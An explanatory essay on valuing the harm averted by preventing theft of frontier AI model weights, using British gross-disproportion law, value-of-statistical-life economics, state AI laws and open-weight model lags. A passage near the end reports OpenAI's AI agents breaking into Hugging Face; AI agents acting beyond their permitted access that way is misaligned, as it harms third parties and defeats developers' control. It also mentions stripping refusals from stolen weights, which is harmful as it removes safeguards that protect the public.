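# How to value the harm averted by preventing theft of frontier AI model weights

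## What does the test ask, and what would it mean for model weights?

The gross disproportion test, a rule of British health and safety law, requires whoever creates a risk to take any available measure that reduces it, unless the measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction. Judges and regulators developed the test for places such as mines, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where the harm is mostly death and injury and officials have long had money values for both. Theft of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, is a less familiar risk. A developer can nearly always spend more on preventing it, and under the test, how much more it should spend depends on how much harm the theft would do. Nobody seems to have published a figure for that harm.

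### What a thief would take

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, but anyone with access to the finished weights and enough storage space can copy them. Whoever has a copy can then run the model if they have enough computing power.

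Customers of a closed model never hold its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter the answers, watch for abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. A thief who has the weights avoids all of these controls and can run the model unmonitored, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and give the files to others. The developer still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall a copy once it has spread.

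Distillation is another way to get some of the same ability. The imitator asks a model a great many questions and trains a second model on the answers. The imitator never gets the weights, and the second model is usually weaker or narrower than the original. Securing the weights better does not stop distillation through the public service, so preventing the harm from that distillation cannot count as a benefit of spending on weight security. Some developers deliberately publish their weights for anyone to download. This gives the public everything a thief would have got and leaves nothing to steal, but the developer chooses when to do it and can test the model beforehand with release in mind.

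Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have become public since. This is limited reassurance, because copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a theft could go unnoticed. Without confirmed cases, there is also no record from which to estimate how often thefts happen, as an engineer could for boiler explosions.

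*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues (2024) at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, provides the usual yardstick for defences. It sets out five security levels, graded by the strongest attacker that a developer at each level could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A gross disproportion test would apply to steps such as moving from one level to the next.

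### The test in British safety law

In the leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner could reasonably have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes the duty only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The burden of proof therefore falls on the party that wants to leave the measure out, and a close result goes against that party. A measure that costs twice its benefit may still be compulsory under Edwards, although it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

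The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses a ratio called the disproportion factor to judge how far a safety measure's cost may exceed its benefit. If cost divided by benefit is larger than the factor, the duty-holder may leave the measure out. HSE holds that the factor rises with the risk, relying on Lord Justice Tucker's remark in Edwards that cost weighs less as risk grows. It also says the judgment should reflect society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. But HSE has no formula for the factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on it, so there are only rules of thumb. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from factors in a submission to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for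 high risks to the public.

Suppose a measure averts 0.01 deaths a year. At a round £2 million per death averted (a value economists derive from what people pay for small cuts in risk), the measure is worth £20,000 a year. With a factor of 10, the employer must take it if it costs up to 10 times that, or £200,000 a year. With a factor of 2, the limit drops to £40,000, and a measure that costs £100,000 a year is no longer compulsory.

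HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a fuller example, in which an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE multiplies the number of casualties of each kind by a value from a table (£1,336,800 for a death at 2003 values, down to £300 for a slight injury), then by the yearly chance and by the 25 years. The explosion would do roughly £37 million of harm, but it is so unlikely that eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283 over the plant's life. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely even here, so the most the company might reasonably have to spend is about £93,000.

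Cost-benefit analysis has a limited role in the test. In most cases HSE's inspectors compare what a firm does with established good practice, and a firm cannot use the analysis to justify departing from that practice or as its whole case. The analysis is most useful where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit. A firm also cannot defend what it does by showing that the rest of the industry does the same, because HSE does not assume that a universal practice is a good one. A firm's ability to pay is irrelevant too.

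Under these rules, a developer of frontier models could not use an estimate of theft losses to excuse the absence of ordinary protections such as access controls. But there is little settled practice for keeping a determined state away from a file that thousands of machines need to read, so decisions about further protections would have to rely more on the calculation than they do in a factory.

### Is the word "gross" on its way out?

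The test has critics in Britain. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", a remark that Nail (2025) quotes with approval in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), carried out for the government, recommended secondary legislation that would require a measure to be proportionate in light of the level of risk and would not mention gross disproportion. Nail's law firm had submitted nearly identical wording, so he is not a neutral judge of its merits. The review also called for the government, rather than individual regulators, to set a national standard for tolerable risk.

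On 13 March 2026, ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in principle, though Minhinick (2026), in *Building our nuclear nation*, notes that they will not carry out some of them as proposed. This one may be among those. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government asked an expert panel to report by June 2026 on how the nuclear sector applies HSE's framework for tolerable risk, and it intends to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which suggests that the phrase will survive. In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers also promised to clarify how proportionality applies to nuclear work under the Health and Safety at Work Act. Progress since then looks slow, as the separate panel that oversees the reforms held its first meeting only in the summer, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Experts attend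 inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026).

So the test appears to stand for now, with a definition to come. Most of the reasoning would still apply even under the taskforce's version. Moving from gross disproportion to plain proportionality would lower the factor towards 1, which is at most a tenfold change on HSE's rules of thumb. Estimates of the harm from a weight theft could easily differ by more than a factor of ten.

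### Proposals for frontier AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gave an early account of how the test might enter AI decisions. They describe a system with two limits that is used in other industries. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, which engineers call keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues offer this system as one option for AI companies and note criticisms of it, including that it is vague and tends to stifle innovation. But because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend that companies rely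 mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards.

Two papers from 2026 return to the idea. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss safety cases, the structured arguments an operator uses to try to show that a system is acceptably safe. They note that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. In their view the ALARP principle eases this problem, because a company may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. It is hard to see how the principle can help unless someone first puts a finite value, or at least a ceiling, on the harm. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability, however small, has infinite value. No finite cost would then be disproportionate, and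 the company would have to take every measure anyone could think of.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, are more doubtful about the whole approach. They treat ALARP as established practice in other industries but regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. They leave the choice of a replacement method as an open problem. Their doubt is fair and applies fully to stolen weights, but developers must still decide how much security is enough. A developer that stops at RAND's level 3 has in effect judged that level 4 is not worth its cost. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies already decide, implicitly, what risk is acceptable each time they develop or deploy a model.

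None of these papers works out how the test would apply to weight security, which Ziosi and colleagues expressly set aside in their discussion of safeguards. No law or company policy appears to apply it there either. The EU's AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it sets no ratio of cost to harm. Some developers require stronger security when a model reaches a capability threshold. Ziosi and colleagues find that Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks weigh risks against benefits, but only to a limited extent and in connection with releasing models. British safety law would not cover most of the problem either, since the 1974 Act concerns risks to health, safety and welfare, which do not include a rival's faster progress in AI. Someone would therefore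 have to choose to apply the test to weights by analogy.

### The test written for weights

Carried over to theft, the rule is that a developer must take a security measure if

cost per year ≤ disproportion factor × fall in yearly chance of theft × harm per theft

The benefit side is the product of the last two terms. Suppose a measure costs £40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%, and the factor is 10. If a theft would do £100 million of harm, the benefit side is £2 million and the ceiling is £20 million, so the developer may decline. The ceiling for the same measure rises to £200 million if a theft would do £1 billion of harm, and the developer must then go ahead.

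Under HSE's accounting rules, the cost term includes only the duty-holder's own costs. These include lost output, which may occur when a guard slows a machine. An isolated network may similarly slow a research team. Any savings to the duty-holder are subtracted from the cost and not usually treated as safety benefits, so the commercial losses a developer avoids by preventing theft would reduce the left-hand side by the same amount. Harm to other people is on the right-hand side, where it is multiplied by the factor.

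The fall in the chance of theft is harder to estimate. There are no confirmed thefts to count, so estimates rest on expert judgment about attackers, who will look for another way in when a developer closes the first. Still, professional security testers can at least argue about the estimates with evidence.

HSE also has a rule for uncertain inputs to a safety calculation, some of which may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the firm has used the extreme value, HSE is not persuaded by a result that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin. With a disproportion factor of 10 and a threefold uncertainty, a measure would have to cost more than 30 times its estimated benefit before the firm was clearly excused from adopting it. If the harm from a theft of model weights were uncertain by a factor of 100, the same reasoning would give a multiple of 1,000, and a developer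 could reject hardly any security measure as too expensive. A developer would object, with some justice, that the less is known about the harm, the more it must spend, without limit. The remedy is to narrow the range of estimated harm. A rough range would be enough, since the UK Government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for nuclear sites that adds no new requirements, allows order-of-magnitude estimates in place of detailed analysis.

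For the chemical plant, HSE could calculate the harm term by adding up a value for each casualty from a published table. The same table could be used for any deaths resulting from the theft of a model. But most of the harm would come from wider access to dangerous capabilities, misuse by people nobody can identify in advance, and a faster race between developers and between states, and there is no such table for these harms.

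## Why is there no standard price for a stolen model?

HSE can list a value for a death because economists have spent decades studying what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. They call the result the value of a statistical life (VSL), and British regulators call it the value of preventing a fatality. Their method shows what a price for a stolen model would require and why none exists.

### Where the value of a life comes from

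Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Nobody knows which one, and nobody has asked any of them to name a price for certain death. The VSL is simply the payment divided by the cut in risk:

VSL = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

A road barrier that prevents one death a year among these people is therefore worth up to $10 million a year to them.

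The evidence comes from choices that people make anyway. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* mentions job choices and consumer purchases in which safety plays a part. If two jobs differ only in that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, the workers who take it are accepting $10 million per expected death. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare large numbers of workers and adjust for education, region, industry and other factors that affect pay. The estimates are still rough, because workers may misjudge the danger and those who take dangerous jobs may mind it less than other people do.

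Surveys can include people who would never take a dangerous job. Researchers ask a cross-section of the public what they would pay for something like a safer car. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and they often offer about the same amount for a large cut in risk as for a small one. The British value is based mainly on surveys, while American agencies rely more on wages.

Since March 2026, the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has put the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The department has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to account for inflation and growth in real incomes. With similar adjustments, the British figure, HSE's £1,336,800 at 2003 values, would be about £2 million to £2.5 million today. At $1.30 to the pound, the American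 value is more than four times as large. Differences in income and method account for the gap, and officials still argue about details. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission cited a comment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi that there was no sound rationale for the commission's proposed approach, which included doubling the value for children.

So even the best-established price for a harm is uncertain by a factor of several. But analysts in one country can at least use the same number and argue about whether to change it.

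### Why the method does not fit theft

The method works because deaths can be counted, people often trade money for safety where economists can observe them, the risks they trade are their own, and the changes in risk are too small to affect anyone's income or the prices they face. All four conditions are hard to meet for weight theft.

HSE's table counts every death the same, whether a fire or a fall caused it, but model thefts differ in the harm they do. Copying a model that rivals will match next month presumably does less harm than copying one that nobody else will match for two years, and a gang that wants to run scams poses a different threat from a state that wants to design weapons. Analysts could count a smaller unit, such as the months for which a particular group has a capability it would otherwise have lacked, but the price of each month would still depend on the group and the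 capability.

Nobody buys small reductions in the chance that someone will steal a frontier model, so there are no trades to observe either. The prices that do exist measure other things. A buyer would pay for a stolen copy according to its value to them, but a poor terrorist could do more damage with it than a rich company. Training cost measures the developer's spending, but the developer still has its model after the theft. A developer's security budget or insurance premium mostly reflects what the developer itself stands to lose.

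A roofer who accepts higher pay for dangerous work is also the person who might fall. When a developer skips a security measure, it keeps the savings while strangers bear most of the risk, including people who have never used the model. A survey could in principle ask those strangers what they would pay to cut the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 3%. People can answer similar questions about road deaths because they know what dying on a road means. To value preventing a theft, they would need to know what usually follows one, and the experts who would write the survey don't know that either.

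Finally, a 1 in 100,000 change in someone's risk of death leaves the rest of the economy as it was, so an analyst can add up many such changes at a constant rate. A theft that let one country catch up with another in AI might change wages, share prices and the military balance, so a constant rate might not apply. The constant rate also fails for large risks to individuals. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million, removing a 1 in 10 risk of death would be worth $1 million at that rate, which is more than most people could pay.

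### Counting only the deaths

One way to price a theft is to estimate the expected deaths it would cause and multiply by the VSL. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft added a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is 10 expected deaths, or $142 million at the American VSL. HSE does much the same for its chemical plant, and the method also works for injuries, since the Department of Transportation sets values for those too.

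This repair is legitimate, because a death from a pathogen designed with a stolen model counts the same in the table as a death in an explosion. But most of the difficulty then lies in estimating the probability, which the VSL doesn't provide. The repair also leaves out fraud, extortion and the loss of a lead over rivals, which may cause great harm without killing anyone. Counting only deaths therefore gives a minimum for the harm, provided the probability is defensible and the theft's other effects are harmful on balance.

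The answer also depends heavily on which unlikely outcomes the analyst includes. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths adds 100 expected deaths, ten times as many as the attack above. Most of the total may therefore come from catastrophes that have never happened.

### Jones's estimate for AI catastrophe

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the VSL to the worst of these. He asks what share of national income would be worth spending to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone. He prices AI catastrophe in general and does not consider theft of weights.

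Jones starts by valuing a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If people will face this risk at some point in the next two decades, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

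In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety. Spending on safety lowers a one-off risk of extinction, with diminishing returns, and each further dollar hurts more to give up because there is less consumption left. The best split is the one at which a dollar does as much good in either use. This gives the condition

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a person consumes $56,000 a year, a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious value for η and 1% for δ, so the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. On these numbers, the person should spend a little under 2% of income on safety.

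The full model drops some of these shortcuts. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of a ten-year period if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this case. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%.

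Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, such as a starting risk from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but zero in a third, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little.

These results are hard to dismiss for assuming too high a risk. Jones starts from a 1% existential risk, while the median estimate in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. His assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk is weaker. Nobody has evidence on what fraction of extinction risk a year's GDP would remove, and the results depend heavily on that number. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he cannot say exactly what the right number is.

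A developer cannot take a harm figure for theft from Jones's work, because he does not estimate how much of the risk comes from stolen models. His slides from August 2025 describe a version of the risk in which bad actors use a future model to design a lethal virus, and he says nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare. Theft would matter for much the same reason, since it would put a dangerous capability in more hands. His value of life implies that avoiding each one-in-a-million rise in the chance that everyone dies would be worth about $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans. But a developer would have to guess how much theft raises that chance, so the resulting dollar figure would also be a guess.

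Jones's finding that it can be best to spend nothing does not carry over to theft either. In his baseline model, the best spending falls to zero when the starting risk is lowered from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk from theft alone might well be that small. But this result also depends on the assumption that spending achieves little. Some of the measures a developer can choose from may remove far more risk per dollar than the average Jones assumes, so his result does not justify skipping basic security such as locking the server room.

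### Risks that everyone shares

Economists derive the VSL from small risks that strike people separately, so there are several objections to using it for catastrophes. One is that a constant rate overstates what people would pay to avoid a large risk. Jones's paper gives some idea of the error. He tries a shortcut that holds the value of money constant and also understates how quickly the return on spending falls. In the baseline case, the shortcut gives 40% of GDP and the full model gives 15.8%, though only part of that gap comes from the constant value of money, and Jones says the shortcut is not valid for amounts that large. The error shrinks quickly as the risk falls. At half the baseline risk, the shortcut gives about 10% and the full model 8.3%. Even a bad theft would probably raise any one person's chance of death by much less than half a percent, so this objection is less damaging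 for weight security than for AI catastrophe as a whole.

Whether the deaths would happen together matters more. If 100,000 people each face a separate 1 in 100,000 risk, about one of them dies. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that all of them die together, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, so the VSL gives $10 million in both cases. Many people would consider the second case worse, because whole families and towns would disappear and nobody would be left to rebuild them. The usual response is to treat the VSL as a minimum and add something for these losses, as Jones does when he includes a future generation. HSE instead allows for society's aversion to large accidents when it judges whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. An analyst should use only one of these methods, because raising both the value of the harm and the disproportion factor would count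 the aversion twice.

To value cleaner air or safer roads, governments already take a rate from workers who chose their risks and apply it to people who had no choice, although this may also seem wrong. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis of this kind implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument does not require longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

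The large numbers that such calculations produce call for some caution. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Jones and two colleagues estimated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid it, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. Americans actually accepted a loss of nearly 4%. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 4% loss brought only partial protection, but the gap is wide. On balance, the value of a statistical life seems usable for the deaths a theft might cause, with an adjustment when the risk to each person is large. The main obstacles to a standard price are estimating the probabilities and valuing the harms other than death.

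### Exchange rates in laws and company rules

Legislators and AI companies have written down dollar amounts alongside numbers of casualties, but these figures don't set a standard price. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty, where a casualty is either a death or a serious injury.

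New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original act set the limit at 100 people or $1 billion, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). That works out at $10 million per casualty. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also used 100 people and $1 billion, according to a California Assembly analysis.

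OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a higher bar. It counts harm as severe if "thousands" of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to "hundreds of billions" of dollars. These words give only an order of magnitude for the dollar value per person. Two hundred billion dollars for 9,000 people would be about $22 million each, and $900 billion for 2,000 people would be $450 million each, so $100 million is a fair middle value. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* mentioned hundreds of billions of dollars but only "many individuals", so it gives no rate.

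OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version of its framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the framework's highest level for cyberattack capability. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is rewriting the framework, but no replacement seems to have appeared. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion and notes that the other framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

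| Text | Casualties | Damage | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, original (Cooley) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion | $10 million per casualty |
| RAISE Act, amended (New York State Senate) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million per casualty |
| SB 53 (California Legislature) | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million per casualty |
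| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | more than 50 killed | more than $1 billion | $20 million per death |
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | roughly $100 million per casualty |

It would be a mistake to use the $20 million as a price, even though it is close to the official American VSL of $14.2 million. The drafters were deciding when certain duties should apply. They needed a number of casualties and an amount of damage that were each large enough to justify regulation, and nothing required the two to be equally bad. When New York legislators halved the number of casualties and left the dollar amount alone, the implied rate doubled, but probably not because they had come to value a life twice as much.

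The thresholds also don't work as prices. An incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property falls below both thresholds, even though the total harm is nearly $1.5 billion at the official VSL. An incident that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody meets the definition. The same definition covers 51 deaths and 5 million deaths, with no distinction between them. The figure of $20 million per casualty would also value a serious injury above the official value of a death if all 50 casualties survived. New York's fines do not measure harm either, since they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

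These laws leave out much of what a price for stolen weights would need to include. Both states require developers to report weight theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that gave a rival country a year's progress but injured nobody would not qualify under that heading. New York also excludes any fall in a company's share value from its definition of damage.

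### The objection to pricing

Critics of cost-benefit analysis have long argued that some harms should have no price, either because lives and money are not comparable or because pricing a wrong makes it look like something a company is allowed to buy. The second reason seems stronger for model theft. If a developer leaves out a security measure because it costs more than the value placed on the expected deaths, the developer has decided what other people's safety is worth, for its own benefit and without asking them. A price also makes guesswork look like measurement, and people tend to stop discussing harms that nobody can quantify.

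The standard reply is that every security budget implies a price, even if no one calculates it. The measure in the earlier example costs £40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. A developer that weighs costs and benefits equally and turns it down is acting as if a theft would do less than £2 billion of harm. If the developer instead accepts a disproportion factor of 10, the implied limit is £200 million.

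A developer's budget for reducing risk can include computing power and time as well as money. OpenAI tightened its controls after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the company's use of computing power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements slow the release of models. These controls mainly concern what the models themselves might do, not theft, but they still show a developer giving up computing power and time to reduce a risk until it considers further reductions not worth the sacrifice.

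The reply is right that choices imply prices, but those prices may not reflect the harm. An implied price may only show that the developer ignored everyone else's losses or never believed the measure would work. Two decisions by the same company may imply prices that differ a hundredfold, and then neither is much of a guide. The reply also doesn't show that a developer is entitled to make the choice for the public.

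British safety regulation already gives the objectors part of what they want, because it sets an upper limit on tolerable risk that applies whatever the cost. A government could set such a limit on the chance that a stolen model leads to mass deaths, without pricing the deaths. Below the limit, someone would still have to decide how much more a developer must spend. Publishing an estimate of the harm would at least let the people at risk dispute it.

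## Who gains access after a theft, and how much sooner?

Before anyone can price a theft, they need to know what it would change. Added access means who can use a capability because of a theft, and how much sooner than they otherwise would. To estimate it, an analyst lists the new holders, works out what each could do with the copy, and asks when each would have had an equal model anyway:

months gained = date of an equal model without the theft − date the stolen copy is usable

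Suppose a gang steals a model on 1 March and needs a month to get it running. The gang gains four months if someone publishes an equally capable model on 1 August, but nothing if that model comes out in mid-March.

"Equal" has to mean equally useful for the holder's purpose. A paying customer can already use a closed model's ordinary abilities, so a customer who steals it mainly gains the uses that the developer blocks. A month of access is worth more to some holders than to others, so a list of holders is more useful than a total.

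### What different thieves would do with a copy

A state that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal list of motives, that exposure would damage the state's diplomatic relations. If the thief offered the model to the public, the developer could recognise it, for instance by having trained it to react to a secret passphrase. The state would also make little money from selling access, since a country such as Russia lacks the chips to undercut OpenAI's prices.

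Anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its refusals easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. A state that stole the weights would then run the model in its own data centres. At first, the theft would add only one holder, though a capable one. The state's access would be permanent in practice because nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy, but the stolen copy would lose its value as the state's own companies caught up.

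A criminal group would find it harder to get enough computing power. Closed developers rarely disclose the size of their models, but Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, gives a rough indication. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, and holding them in memory would take about ten of the largest data-centre chips. The group could rent machines with that much memory under a false name or break into someone else's. Criminals already run AI at other people's expense, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes, but they use whatever model the victim has installed. Running a stolen frontier model would take much larger machines than most victims own.

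The group must also choose between selling the model's answers and selling the files. Selling the files makes every buyer a possible competitor and raises the chance that someone posts a copy online, so a group that sells answers has a reason to guard the files. Banerjee thinks other states might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts the weights are worth that much if published models are only a couple of months behind. Police could end the group's access by seizing every copy, but they could seldom be sure they had seized them all.

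After a public leak, one person can remove the safeguards and repost the altered files for everyone else. Most people who download them won't have the hardware to run the model, but they could pay a hosting company to run it. Reputable companies would probably refuse stolen files, but others might not. Some of the people who gain access would have good intentions. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests, so it used published models instead.

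A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, but nobody can reverse a leak. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and switched the models off for all customers worldwide. Anyone with a stolen copy could have kept using it.

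### How far behind are published models?

Without a theft, criminals and the general public would get an equally capable model when some developer published the weights of one. The lag of these "open-weight" models behind the best closed models gives a first estimate of how many months sooner a theft would give these groups access.

The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index of ability, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. AISI measured only the skills needed for cyberattacks and found a lag of four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

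AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

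More recent estimates disagree. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that longer lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* mentions an estimate that Chinese models could fall nine months behind as they lose access to chips and to American models' answers.

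The measurements could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup for them. A gap of three to nine months seems a fair range for general ability.

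These lags start on the day a closed model is released, but a thief may steal the weights before or after that day. The table shows the months gained if the stolen copy works immediately.

| Time of theft | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| On the day of release | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 months after release | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The date of the theft matters about as much as the choice of lag. A developer therefore gains most by protecting a model before release and in the first months afterwards, and little by protecting one that others have already matched.

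A state that obtains stolen weights gains the time until its own developers would have matched the model or an equal one would have been published, whichever comes first. Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest open-weight models, according to the analyst firm RedMonk in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. China would therefore gain at most roughly the open-weight lag, and less if its companies have better unpublished models. Without the theft, a country with no advanced developers would have to wait for an equal model to be published.

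### When the average misleads

The lag of open-weight models is the age of the closed model they have just matched, which may differ from the time they will take to match today's best. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives these figures and cautions that the gap applies to a given level of ability. A thief who stole Fable 5 that month might have stayed ahead of open-weight models for much longer than 3.4 months.

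The danger of a theft may also depend on one particular skill. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did well on general benchmarks. Its developer, Moonshot, reported that it even beat Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch, so for that skill, a thief would have gained nothing by stealing Fable 5 instead of downloading Kimi K3. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, found it well below the newest closed models at cyberattacks.

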